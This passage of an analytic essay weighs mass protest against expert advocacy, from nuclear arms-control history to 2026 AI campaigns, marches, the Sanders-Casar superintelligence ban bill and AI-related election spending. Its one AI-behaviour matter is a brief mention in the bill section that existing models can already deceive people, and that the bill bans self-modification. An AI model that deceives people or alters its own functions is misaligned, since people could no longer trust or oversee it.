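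The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had more mass protest and expert advocacy behind it than SALT II. Its supporters could also point to seismologists' work in the 1980s, which had weakened the old objection that cheating would go undetected. They still lost in the Senate, where they needed two-thirds of the votes and Republicans had a majority. Polls showed that most Americans favoured the treaty, but few cared enough about it to worry senators.

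The prohibition treaty is harder to assess. Campaigners and friendly governments worked on it together for years, starting with conferences on what a nuclear war would do to people. The main coalition, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. The treaty bans possession as well as use. *Seismic Impact* (Reed 2024) calls it a transformative success but accepts that no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has signed it or changed its policy. By the definitions used here, it is a signed treaty but not yet disarmament, because it has destroyed no weapons. Its supporters expected this and hoped to build a stigma that might work over decades, so 2026 is probably too early to call it a failure.

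New START, which Barack Obama and the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both leaders wanted the treaty, and their negotiators produced it without a protest movement on the scale of the 1980s demanding it. The two governments extended it in 2021, the only extension it allowed. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits.

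Specialists had warned about that date for years. Cortright asked both governments to keep to the limits and begin new talks, and former officials and academics signed a similar appeal. But in 2021 Robinson had already described nuclear disarmament as largely the concern of "a professional niche community". The expiry shows that expert agreement on a treaty's value cannot preserve it when the leaders are indifferent or at odds, and that losing a treaty may do them very little harm with voters. It does not prove that a mass movement would have saved the limits, because the war in Ukraine would have made a new treaty difficult whatever anyone in Washington demanded.

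### Knopf's study

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf has made the most systematic attempt to find out whether protest made the United States more willing to negotiate. His 1998 book, *Domestic Society and International Cooperation*, examines the campaigns against nuclear testing, against ABMs and for the freeze, and adds a statistical test. He had marched for the freeze as a student and worked against the MX missile as an intern, so he was not neutral, but his findings are more modest than most former campaigners' accounts.

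He traces three main pathways from a movement to a policy. In the first, activists combine with wider public opinion to create electoral pressure, as when a president fears losing votes over the arms race. In the second, they help to break up agreement among political elites or change which coalition wins in Congress, as in the ABM vote. In the third, bureaucrats who already want arms control pick up a movement's ideas because they are useful in internal arguments. Knopf's 1991 dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, adds a fourth, in which foreign governments use the protest in their own diplomacy. For example, Khrushchev's announcement of a test halt in 1958 put pressure on Eisenhower because so many people already wanted one.

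Each pathway should leave different evidence, so a historian can look for it without deciding whether protest "worked" in general. If protest influenced policy through electoral pressure, officials should have written about votes and polls, as Reagan's staff did. If it worked through the bureaucracy, the movement's idea should appear in the memos of an agency that already wanted something similar.

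*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) statistically analyses American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, taking several possible causes into account together. Protest was a significant source of decisions to seek talks. This result counts against two views that Knopf was disputing among his colleagues, that domestic politics is mainly an obstacle to cooperation and that the public only reacts to what leaders do.

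*Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018) distinguishes two effects of protest on the agenda. The freeze movement made the Reagan administration act on arms control sooner than it had planned, but did not get its own proposal adopted. The test-ban movement went further and determined which issue the government took up. Eisenhower had been open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as sharing civilian nuclear technology, until American and foreign protest made testing the first priority. Knopf found that protesters had little influence on the terms once serious bargaining began, but could help again when a treaty reached the Senate.

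This matches the test ban and the American side of the 1980s well. It fits the zero option less well, because Western European protest helped introduce a specific term before the talks opened, and that term ended up in the treaty. Counting the zero option as part of the agenda might resolve the conflict, but then the distinction between agenda and terms explains less than it seems to.

The statistical result is also limited because American presidents made few decisions about strategic arms talks during the Cold War, and one year's decision affected the next. Protest tends to rise with weapons spending and international tension, and leaders may seek talks in such years because they are frightened too. A regression can adjust for well-measured tension, but a few decades of one country's history allow only limited adjustment. The study explains willingness to talk rather than success in reaching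 a treaty, which in the case of START came nine years later.

### Which cases get compared

Protest was not randomly distributed across the cases in this comparison. Meyer borrows the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that the losers in a political fight try to bring in more people. Nuclear experts mostly work through official channels while officials are listening and turn to the public after they have lost, as Bethe and Wiesner did in 1967. Mass protest therefore tends to appear in the difficult cases, where a government has already refused, while experts tend to work alone where someone in power is willing to listen.

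This makes a simple count of successes misleading. If experts working alone got what they wanted in three cases out of four, and campaigns with mass protest in only two out of four, the protest might still have helped in every case where it occurred, just as hospitals help their patients even though those patients die more often than people at home. Nunn and Lugar succeeded without marches, but nobody knows how Bethe's opposition to Sentinel would have fared without the suburban protests.

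Historians also choose cases that produced results, so the test ban and the ABM Treaty have large literatures, while campaigns that produced nothing tend to be overlooked. In the first campaign after the war, in 1945 and 1946, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb lobbied Congress and tried to rouse the public. They won civilian control of atomic energy in the United States. They also wanted international control, and had prominent supporters in the government, but the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on it. Anyone who leaves out this failure will overrate what expert advocacy can do when two rivals distrust each other.

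The eight or nine agreements are also not independent of one another. Bethe worked on the test ban, the ABM debate and the criticism of SDI. The 1963 treaty reduced fallout, which removed one reason to march for a full ban, and the failure of SALT II helped to create the freeze movement. With so few cases, reclassifying a single one can change the pattern. The end of nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, can be credited to mass protest or to the Soviet collapse. If it is credited to the collapse, the record has no case of a mass movement closing down a major nuclear programme without a government that was already half willing.

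## Statistical studies and experiments on protest and lobbying

Comparing treaties can't show how much protest added, because large protests tend to occur where governments are already refusing to change policy. Some social scientists have therefore tried to measure influence across many decisions or test it in experiments. Giugni and Bosi, in *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment*, describe a broad consensus that protest affects those in power, but less agreement on how to measure the effect. Few of these studies deal with nuclear weapons. The research is most useful for judging whether the kinds of influence historians describe are plausible and roughly how large they might be.

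### Protest, allies and public opinion

In *Useless Protest?* (2007), the political scientist Marco Giugni compared American protest about peace, the environment and nuclear power. He counted protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times between 1975 and 1995, then checked whether policy changed the following year. For the peace movement, he measured policy by the share of federal spending that went to defence.

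He tested three ways protest might work. It might change policy directly. It might first win over politicians or the public, who then change policy. Or it might work only when politicians or the public are already on the movement's side, which he calls a joint effect.

Giugni found no sign that peace protest directly reduced defence spending. Spending grew faster after years with more protest, with a coefficient of 0.45 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but with so few years of data this could easily be chance. Protest also predicted more pro-peace statements by politicians, again with a coefficient of 0.45, but those statements did not predict lower spending. Similarly, in 1982 Reagan softened his language but kept asking for more weapons.

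For the environmental and antinuclear movements, protest predicted policy change better when combined with political support or favourable public opinion. Environmental spending rose after years that combined protest with supportive statements from politicians, and nuclear power's share of electricity fell after years that combined protest with public opposition to nuclear power. No combination predicted lower defence spending. Giugni had expected the peace movement to have the most difficulty influencing policy, because foreign governments limit what a state can do about defence and military policy affects the state's core interests.

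He also used the money that political committees linked to each movement spent on friendly candidates as a rough measure of lobbying. It predicted policy no better than protest did. This is one of the few direct comparisons of protest and lobbying, but campaign money is a poor measure of the influence of a physicist advising a Senate committee.

These results are fragile. Each test used between 15 and 20 yearly observations and covered one cause at a time. Of the 25 joint effects that Giugni tested, six met his loosest standard of significance, where chance alone would produce two or three, and one of the six went against the movement. He argues that controlling for other causes would probably have made protest look weaker still, but international tension could have increased both protest and military spending, hiding any restraint that protest produced. Defence spending is also a crude measure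 of nuclear restraint. Congress halved the planned MX force while the overall budget was growing, and Giugni's measure doesn't capture that cut.

Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, went back to the same research with a different method and added Italy and Switzerland. They picked out 30 periods of unusually strong or weak protest, recorded whether each movement had public opinion and parliamentary allies on its side, and looked for combinations that came before a change in policy. They allowed two years for the change, or five in the case of nuclear power. Their data give these totals:

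| Movement | Strong protest, then policy change | Weak protest, then policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 3 of 4 periods | 0 of 5 periods |
| Against nuclear power | 1 of 4 periods | 1 of 4 periods |
| Peace | 1 of 6 periods | 5 of 7 periods |

Peace protest probably coincides with less policy change in the bottom row because people march when governments are arming and stop when tension falls and budgets shrink, not because marching backfires. The United States appears as strong protest without change in 1981–83, and as change without protest in 1987–89. The two-year limit also means that the 1982 marches could not be credited with a treaty signed in 1987.

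Giugni and Yamasaki conclude that protest never changed policy without help from other factors. Their own coding supports this less clearly than they suggest, because environmental policy changed after strong protest in Switzerland in 1985–86 and in the United States in 1987–90, when they classed both public opinion and parliamentary support as weak. They accept that slightly different cutoffs for such classifications can alter the results. Their data suggest that protest needs allies but do not establish it, though historians of the freeze such as Freeman reach a similar view by other methods.

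### Rain on the Tea Party

A better test would change the size of a protest without changing anything else about the place. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) tried to use rain for such a test. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States that drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people. Rain kept some people away. If two counties were equally likely to have rain that day but only one did, later political differences between them might be due to the size of the rally.

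Where it stayed dry, Republicans won votes from an extra 1% of the county's population in the 2010 House elections, on top of an average of about 15%. Each additional protester brought the party an estimated 12 more votes. People in dry districts were also six percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly a year and a half later. Their representatives in Congress cast roughly one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative lobby group scored in 2010. A change of this size can matter when a vote is close, as in 1982, when the House rejected the nuclear freeze by two votes.

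Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked by bringing together local activists, who then recruited and persuaded their neighbours. The effect did not fade as politicians got better information from polls and elections, which it should have done if they had only been using the crowds to gauge public opinion. The team also checked the weather on other dates between 1980 and 2008 and found no date on which it had as large an apparent effect.

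The statistician Andrew Gelman was unconvinced. In *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), he reckoned that the 2,758 counties in the main analysis amounted to something more like five or ten independent observations, because rain falls over whole regions at once. He still found it plausible that protests work by energising activists, but mainly because of other evidence.

Another objection is to the method itself, which assumes that rain affected the elections only by keeping protesters at home. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon searched 289 studies and listed 194 things that the weather may influence, each another possible route from rain to an outcome. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that rain could also have reduced press coverage of the rallies. Correcting for popular feeling also raised their estimate of protest's effect, when it should have lowered it if popular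 feeling had been making protest look more powerful than it was. They suggest that undercounting at small rallies may be the reason.

The estimate of 12 votes per protester is probably too uncertain to apply to any other movement. Also, the Tea Party could get much of what it wanted by electing Republicans, but electing Democrats in 1982 could not produce the treaty with the Soviet Union that the freeze campaign wanted.

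### Experiments with politicians

Experiments avoid the problem of the weather because the researcher decides at random who sees what. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, persuaded 269 Belgian politicians, among them party leaders and ministers, to watch invented television reports about a march for better treatment of asylum seekers. Each politician saw two reports of about a minute. The demand was always the same, but the reports varied in four features that the sociologist Charles Tilly thought made protest persuasive:

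- worthiness, by showing either a calm march or broken windows and arrests;
- unity, by giving the marchers a single message or a mixture of causes;
- numbers, by reporting about 500 people or more than 5,000;
- commitment, by announcing another march or saying that none was planned.

After each report, the politicians rated the importance of the issue, their agreement with the marchers and their willingness to act, on scales from 0 to 10. A larger crowd raised all three ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and unity among the marchers had about the same effect. Peaceful behaviour increased agreement by 0.4 points but did not make politicians more willing to act. Commitment made little difference. A march with all four strengths scored 6.4 for agreement, against 5.3 for one with none of them.

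The politicians' existing beliefs mattered far more than the features of the march. The model predicted an agreement score of 8.6 for a politician whose background and views were as favourable as possible to asylum seekers, and 2.4 for one at the opposite extreme. Yet the features of the march shifted supporters and opponents by similar amounts. Wouters and Walgrave tested 48 ways a politician's background might have changed the effect and found none significant.

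For the 1980s, this suggests that a huge, orderly crowd with one demand could move many politicians slightly, and would matter most where a few votes decided the result. Forsberg had given the freeze campaign its single demand in 1980 for much the same reason. But the experiment can't show that protest works better than no protest, because every politician saw a protest of some kind. It also recorded what politicians said, a minute after seeing the protest, that they might do, and those intentions may change once they meet with their party. Experiments on politicians are still uncommon. Leuschner (2024) observes that most research on particular protest tactics reveals little about how politicians immediately react.

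### Radical wings and warnings about AI

Researchers have run many more experiments on ordinary citizens, who are easier to recruit. *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (Wouters, 2019) argues that the features Tilly listed and a diverse crowd also win public support. Other experiments test what happens when one part of a movement breaks the law.

For *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments and found that people supported a movement less when its members blocked traffic, damaged property or did other things that seemed harmful. The dilemma is that such actions also attract the most attention.

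Extreme tactics may not reduce support for a movement's moderates. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments in which 2,772 people read about campaigns for animal rights and against climate change. Participants who read about both a moderate and a radical group supported the moderate group more when the radical group used extreme tactics, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without extreme tactics did not have this effect.

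Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group, so other news that week could account for some of the rise.

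None of these studies measured a change in policy, and participants judged the groups soon after hearing about them. The studies give some reason to think that the radical and moderate wings of a movement can help each other, as long as the public can tell them apart. The freeze campaign of the early 1980s was much less of a test of this, because its typical tactics were ballot measures and town meetings.

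*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports an experiment on whether talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI is already causing, as critics often complain. The 10,800 participants, in the United States and Britain, read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias or misinformation. Participants were still more concerned about the present harms.

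The result removes one objection to campaigning about extreme risks, but it does not show that the worry lasts or affects anyone's vote. In the 1980s, too, persuading the public was easier than changing policy. Most Americans already favoured a nuclear freeze, but Congress still funded the MX missile.

### Lobbying and the preferences of the rich

The largest study of American lobbying is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They assembled a sample of 98 issues by asking lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, and followed those issues from 1999 to 2002. They also interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed at all after four years, but when it did change, it often changed substantially.

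Money was a surprisingly poor predictor of who won, though Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that it is useless. They argue that existing policy already reflects the advantages of groups that won earlier fights, so a rich group defending the status quo has little left to gain. Wealthy organisations also often work alongside poorer ones, which makes the two sides more equal than they would appear from a list of donors. Support from government officials was a somewhat better predictor of success than money.

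Most of these lobbyists represented businesses, trade associations or professions, and few of their issues resembled arms control, but the bias towards existing policy probably applies there too. It favours specialists who want to stop something new and works against those who want to cancel a weapon already in production. It can also work against a treaty with an expiry date, as it did with New START in 2026, when doing nothing meant losing the limits.

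In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy and recorded whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income Americans, the views of those near the top tenth by income, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

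Gilens and Page found that the American government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent Americans favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Interest groups also had a clear effect. Once the analysis accounted for both affluent Americans and interest groups, the preferences of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

Critics replied that the middle class and the rich seldom disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups took the same side on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the original model could show average citizens having little influence even if they had a good deal of it. Regression cannot easily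 separate the influence of two groups whose views are so similar.

A near-even split does not prove equal influence either, because governments leave most things as they are, and a group that happens to oppose change will often win without doing anything. The safest conclusion is that popularity alone rarely gets a policy adopted, as the freeze campaign found.

This research provides little evidence about scientists' influence, though it is often cited to show that insiders beat the public. The "economic elites" in Gilens and Page are people with high incomes, most of whom have no more access to a president than a schoolteacher does. Polls also don't measure protest, which may matter precisely because it makes politicians fear a public preference they could otherwise ignore.

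### Harrison's estimates

None of these methods gives a figure for protest's influence on the treaties of the 1980s, but Charlie Harrison (2023) estimated it by judgement in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, written during a summer research project on whether protest could restrain AI. He put protest's influence at 20–40% for Reagan's move towards arms control, 5–15% for the treaties that followed, 5–15% for Kazakhstan's decision to give up nuclear weapons, and 1–15% for Sweden's decision in the 1960s not to build them.

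The figures are based on two to five hours of reading per case. Harrison calls the ranges confidence intervals, but he did not calculate them from data. He discloses this and his participation in several AI protests. He looked for cases where protest might have mattered, so his list can't show how often protest fails.

His account of the freeze contains mistakes that he might have caught in a longer study. He describes Reagan as moving towards a "nuclear freeze", but Reagan opposed a freeze throughout. He also says that Reagan accused the Soviet Union of manipulating protesters and then told the protesters "I'm with you", but Reagan's best-known accusations came after that remark.

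The two nuclear estimates are compatible. If protest affected the treaties only by changing Reagan's approach, they imply that this change raised the chance of the treaties by roughly 25 to 40 percentage points. That assumption leaves out Western Europe, where protest helped produce the zero option by a different route, so the 5–15% estimate could be too low for the INF Treaty. It could also be too high if Gorbachev would have reached an agreement with almost any American president.

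Harrison spent much longer, 70 to 80 hours, studying Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, and surveyed six historians. Opposition to the crops grew between 1996 and 1999, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and by 1999 European governments had in effect stopped approving new crops. Harrison estimates the influence of protest on that moratorium at 30–50%.

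He found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the GM campaign. Small, theatrical protests got wide coverage when mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had already made people uneasy about food and biology. The campaigners also had allies in several governments, including Green parties, and individual countries could ban the crops on their own. In 2023 Harrison considered the lack of such allies the main obstacle for protest against AI. The GM case fits the idea of a joint effect better than anything in the nuclear record, but European governments did not have to persuade a military rival to give up GM crops too.

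### What a percentage of influence means

Harrison defines his percentages as the probability of an event with protest minus its probability without protest. They are easy to misread as shares of the credit.

Suppose a treaty has a 30% chance in a given decade without a protest movement and a 40% chance with one. In 100 decades with the movement, about 40 would produce a treaty. If protest never prevents a treaty, about 30 of those 40 would have produced one anyway, and the other 10 would have produced one only because of the protest.

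Two historians could put the effect of protest at 10% and 25% and agree completely, because there are several correct ways to describe it. Harrison measures influence by the rise in probability, and protest raised the probability of a treaty by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40%. This made a treaty a third more likely. Once we know that a treaty was signed, there is a 25% chance (10 out of 40) that it would not have happened without the protest.

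Now add expert advocacy, with these invented probabilities of a treaty:

| | Without expert advocacy | With expert advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Without protest | 25% | 30% |
| With protest | 30% | 40% |

Removing protest lowers the 40% in the bottom corner by 10 points, and so does removing the experts. Removing both lowers it by only 15 points. By this test, each cause accounts for two-thirds of the gain, and their shares add up to 133%. In the extreme case, where a treaty is certain with both causes and impossible if either is missing, each would account for 100%.

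Shares can also add up to less than 100%. If either protest or expert advocacy would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each gets a share of zero, even though removing both would have prevented the treaty. The shares add up to 100% only when each cause contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present, and Giugni's results, though weak, suggest that protest doesn't work that way.

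In the table, protest adds 5 points without experts and 10 with them. A donor choosing between a march and a research institute would want to know which situation applied and how much each option cost, and could not learn either by dividing up the credit for 1987.

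## What public campaigns on AI have achieved

Campaigners who want governments to restrain AI have had to make that choice, and by December 2026 they had a short record of their own. Their marches were tiny compared with the antinuclear marches of the 1980s. They did much better at the ballot box, though mostly against data centers rather than AI systems themselves.

### From PauseAI to the coalitions of 2026

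For years, most people who feared that AI might cause a catastrophe worked quietly inside AI companies, governments and think tanks. PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful systems, was among the first groups to protest in public. Its early demonstrations were often very small. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, explained that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late-2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest.

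On 28 February 2026, PauseAI's British branch and the group Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest yet specifically about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that many marchers did not follow AI policy closely. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to say that they would support a pause if every competitor also paused and independent auditors verified it. PauseAI's invitation, *March Against the Machines*, claimed that one company head had already said so.

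| Date in 2026 | Place | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | About 300 |
| March | San Francisco | A few dozen to about 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Hundreds |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October | About 50 American cities and campuses | Dozens or fewer at the two sites with a reported count |
| 1 November | Berlin | About 90 |
| 21 November | London | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
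| 5 December | London | Hundreds |

Turnout did not rise steadily. *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) shows photographs of a July march between three companies' offices. But *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported only about two dozen protesters in the same city on 17 September, nine days after two Anthropic researchers' warnings about human extinction drew a surge of attention to the subject. Campaigners also took one of those warnings to Downing Street that week (*'10% Chance of Extinction'*, IBTimes UK, 2026). The rally in Berlin was timed for the day before a government technology summit, and its organisers' press release, *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (PauseAI Deutschland, 2026), said 153 professors had backed their appeal for an agreement on AI safety.

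The November march in London may have been the largest. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at around 1,000, while the Turkish news agency Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports hundreds. Even by the higher figure, the march was 1/400 the size of the one in Britain against the Euromissiles in October 1983.

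The coalitions grew faster than the crowds at protests. In March 2026 a teachers' union, an actors' union, Christian organisations and PauseAI were among the signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which called for keeping humans in charge of AI. Vael Gates had founded Humans in Control that January to build support across party lines and make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election. In November Gates argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that donors had given such groups far too little compared with other work on AI safety. As the founder of one such group, Gates had an interest in saying so, but a shortage of paid organisers would help to explain the small crowds.

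In April someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI immediately condemned the attack, while many people with no connection to the movement cheered it online.

### The walkout of 20 October

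Several climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched Irreplaceable in August 2026. On 20 October it held a national walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses, including Los Angeles and New York.

The event page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 18 partners at first and 22 later. They included the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement (a climate group), the consumer group Public Citizen, the union National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race, which had organised the protests in San Francisco. The page carried supporters' promise not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits, so people could join because of a lost job or a nearby data centre even if they were not worried about extinction.

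The student walkout's central demand was a halt to AI development while the public and Congress settled the rules. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described it as a national freeze. Forsberg's "Call" had been more specific about what would stop, and it applied to both superpowers.

Irreplaceable itself made the comparison with the nuclear freeze. A month earlier, *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) had drawn lessons for AI from the same movement. In Irreplaceable's brief account, experts called the freeze naive, a million people filled Central Park, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". Some experts did oppose the freeze, but Forsberg was an expert herself, and former senior officials endorsed her proposal. A million is the highest estimate of the crowd. NATO's new missiles still reached Europe the year after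 the rally. The page also says "They walked out in 1982", though the rally was held on a Saturday, 12 June 1982.

The page relied heavily on experts to make its own case. Of the seven people it quoted on the dangers of AI, five were current or recently departed employees of OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other two were senators.

About two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, with signs including "Water For People, Not Data Centers". News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City. There seems to be no national count. If the average rally drew between 24 and 100 people, the total would have been between 1,200 and 5,000, though a few big rallies elsewhere could have raised it. The partners clearly found it easier to lend their names than to turn out their members. Leaders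 of the nuclear freeze privately made a similar complaint about their long list of endorsements, although they could still draw enough people to fill Central Park.

### What people think and how much they care

The crowds have been small even though many people are uneasy about AI. Transformer reported that by the spring of 2026 most Americans felt uncomfortable about the direction AI was taking. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, AI had a worse net rating among voters than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. In Britain, 72% told the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2025 that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

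Such answers do not amount to support for a freeze. Someone who is uneasy about AI may want only better labels on AI-generated pictures, and the British respondents were asked what would make them comfortable, not what they would give up to get it. In a 2025 American poll that came closer to the campaigners' demand, 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. That is a large minority, but well short of the 72% of Americans who supported the nuclear freeze.

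People also worry less about AI's threat to human existence, PauseAI's main concern, than about its other risks. In a 2025 poll for the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to raise public awareness of AI, this threat came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. This agrees with what Hoes and Gilardi found in their experiment with headlines.

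The strongest evidence that voters ranked AI highly comes from NBC's exit poll in November 2026, in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, which were on the ballot in many places. Voters also more readily call an issue a major factor than name it as the most important one. The figure does not show which way AI moved anyone's vote.

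### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House, put the campaigners' largest demand into a bill. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at virtually all mental tasks. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the ban would also cover any system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Some violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

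The bill would also stop development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before building such a system and get approval before releasing it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or modify the system's own functions. The ban's scope would depend largely on how the department defined these characteristics, because existing models can already deceive people to some extent. The department would also work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

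Sanders and Casar announced the bill before the warnings from inside the AI companies began on 8 September, although they didn't publish it until 23 September. Irreplaceable's page quotes Sanders from a 3 September press release whose web address mentions both the ban and the pause. The resignations therefore can't have inspired the bill, but they probably brought it more attention.

The bill is also hard to trace to marches, which had drawn a few hundred people at most by then. In February Sanders had visited Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. They had treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades and had only recently turned to it. If that meeting shaped the bill, expert advocacy deserves at least part of the credit. Sanders also had his own reasons, since he had spent his career attacking the power of billionaires.

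Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Other campaigners were more reserved. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that some critics, including people in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

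The bill had almost no chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. The day before the bill's release, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical demands did not help moderates unless extreme tactics came with them, so any supporters who hope that such a severe proposal will make milder ones look reasonable may be disappointed.

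### Money and votes in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. That June, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) had described the large sums going into the campaign. Most of the money went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they stay independent of the candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts their spending at $72.3 million by 6 November.

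Leading the Future, which opposed most AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It and its allies spent $27.9 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that $8.2 million of this went towards defeating Alex Bores in a New York primary. The winner, Micah Lasher, later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. In November the group lost all three competitive races it had entered.

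Groups that favoured regulation spent $44.4 million. The largest network, Public First, got $40 million from Anthropic and supported candidates in both parties. In July it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The Democrats it supported won in November, but most of the Republicans lost.

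Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reported $2.5 million in advertisements against senators in Ohio and Kansas. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action, a progressive group, warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety rules.

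Gage credits the two newer groups with beating all 11 of their targets. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so they had ten targets between them. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and Gage accepts that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, is more informative because he was a Democrat and lost anyway, but he is only one case.

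Campaign spending is also hard to classify as either mass protest or expert advocacy. Television advertisements paid for by an AI company are not mass protest in the way that a voting drive by thousands of volunteers is. Much of the "pro-safety" success came from one part of the industry outspending another.

Analysts disagree about whether AI decided many votes. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that AI does not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue that AI touched on issues that decided votes, such as the economy and a sense that the government serves the rich.

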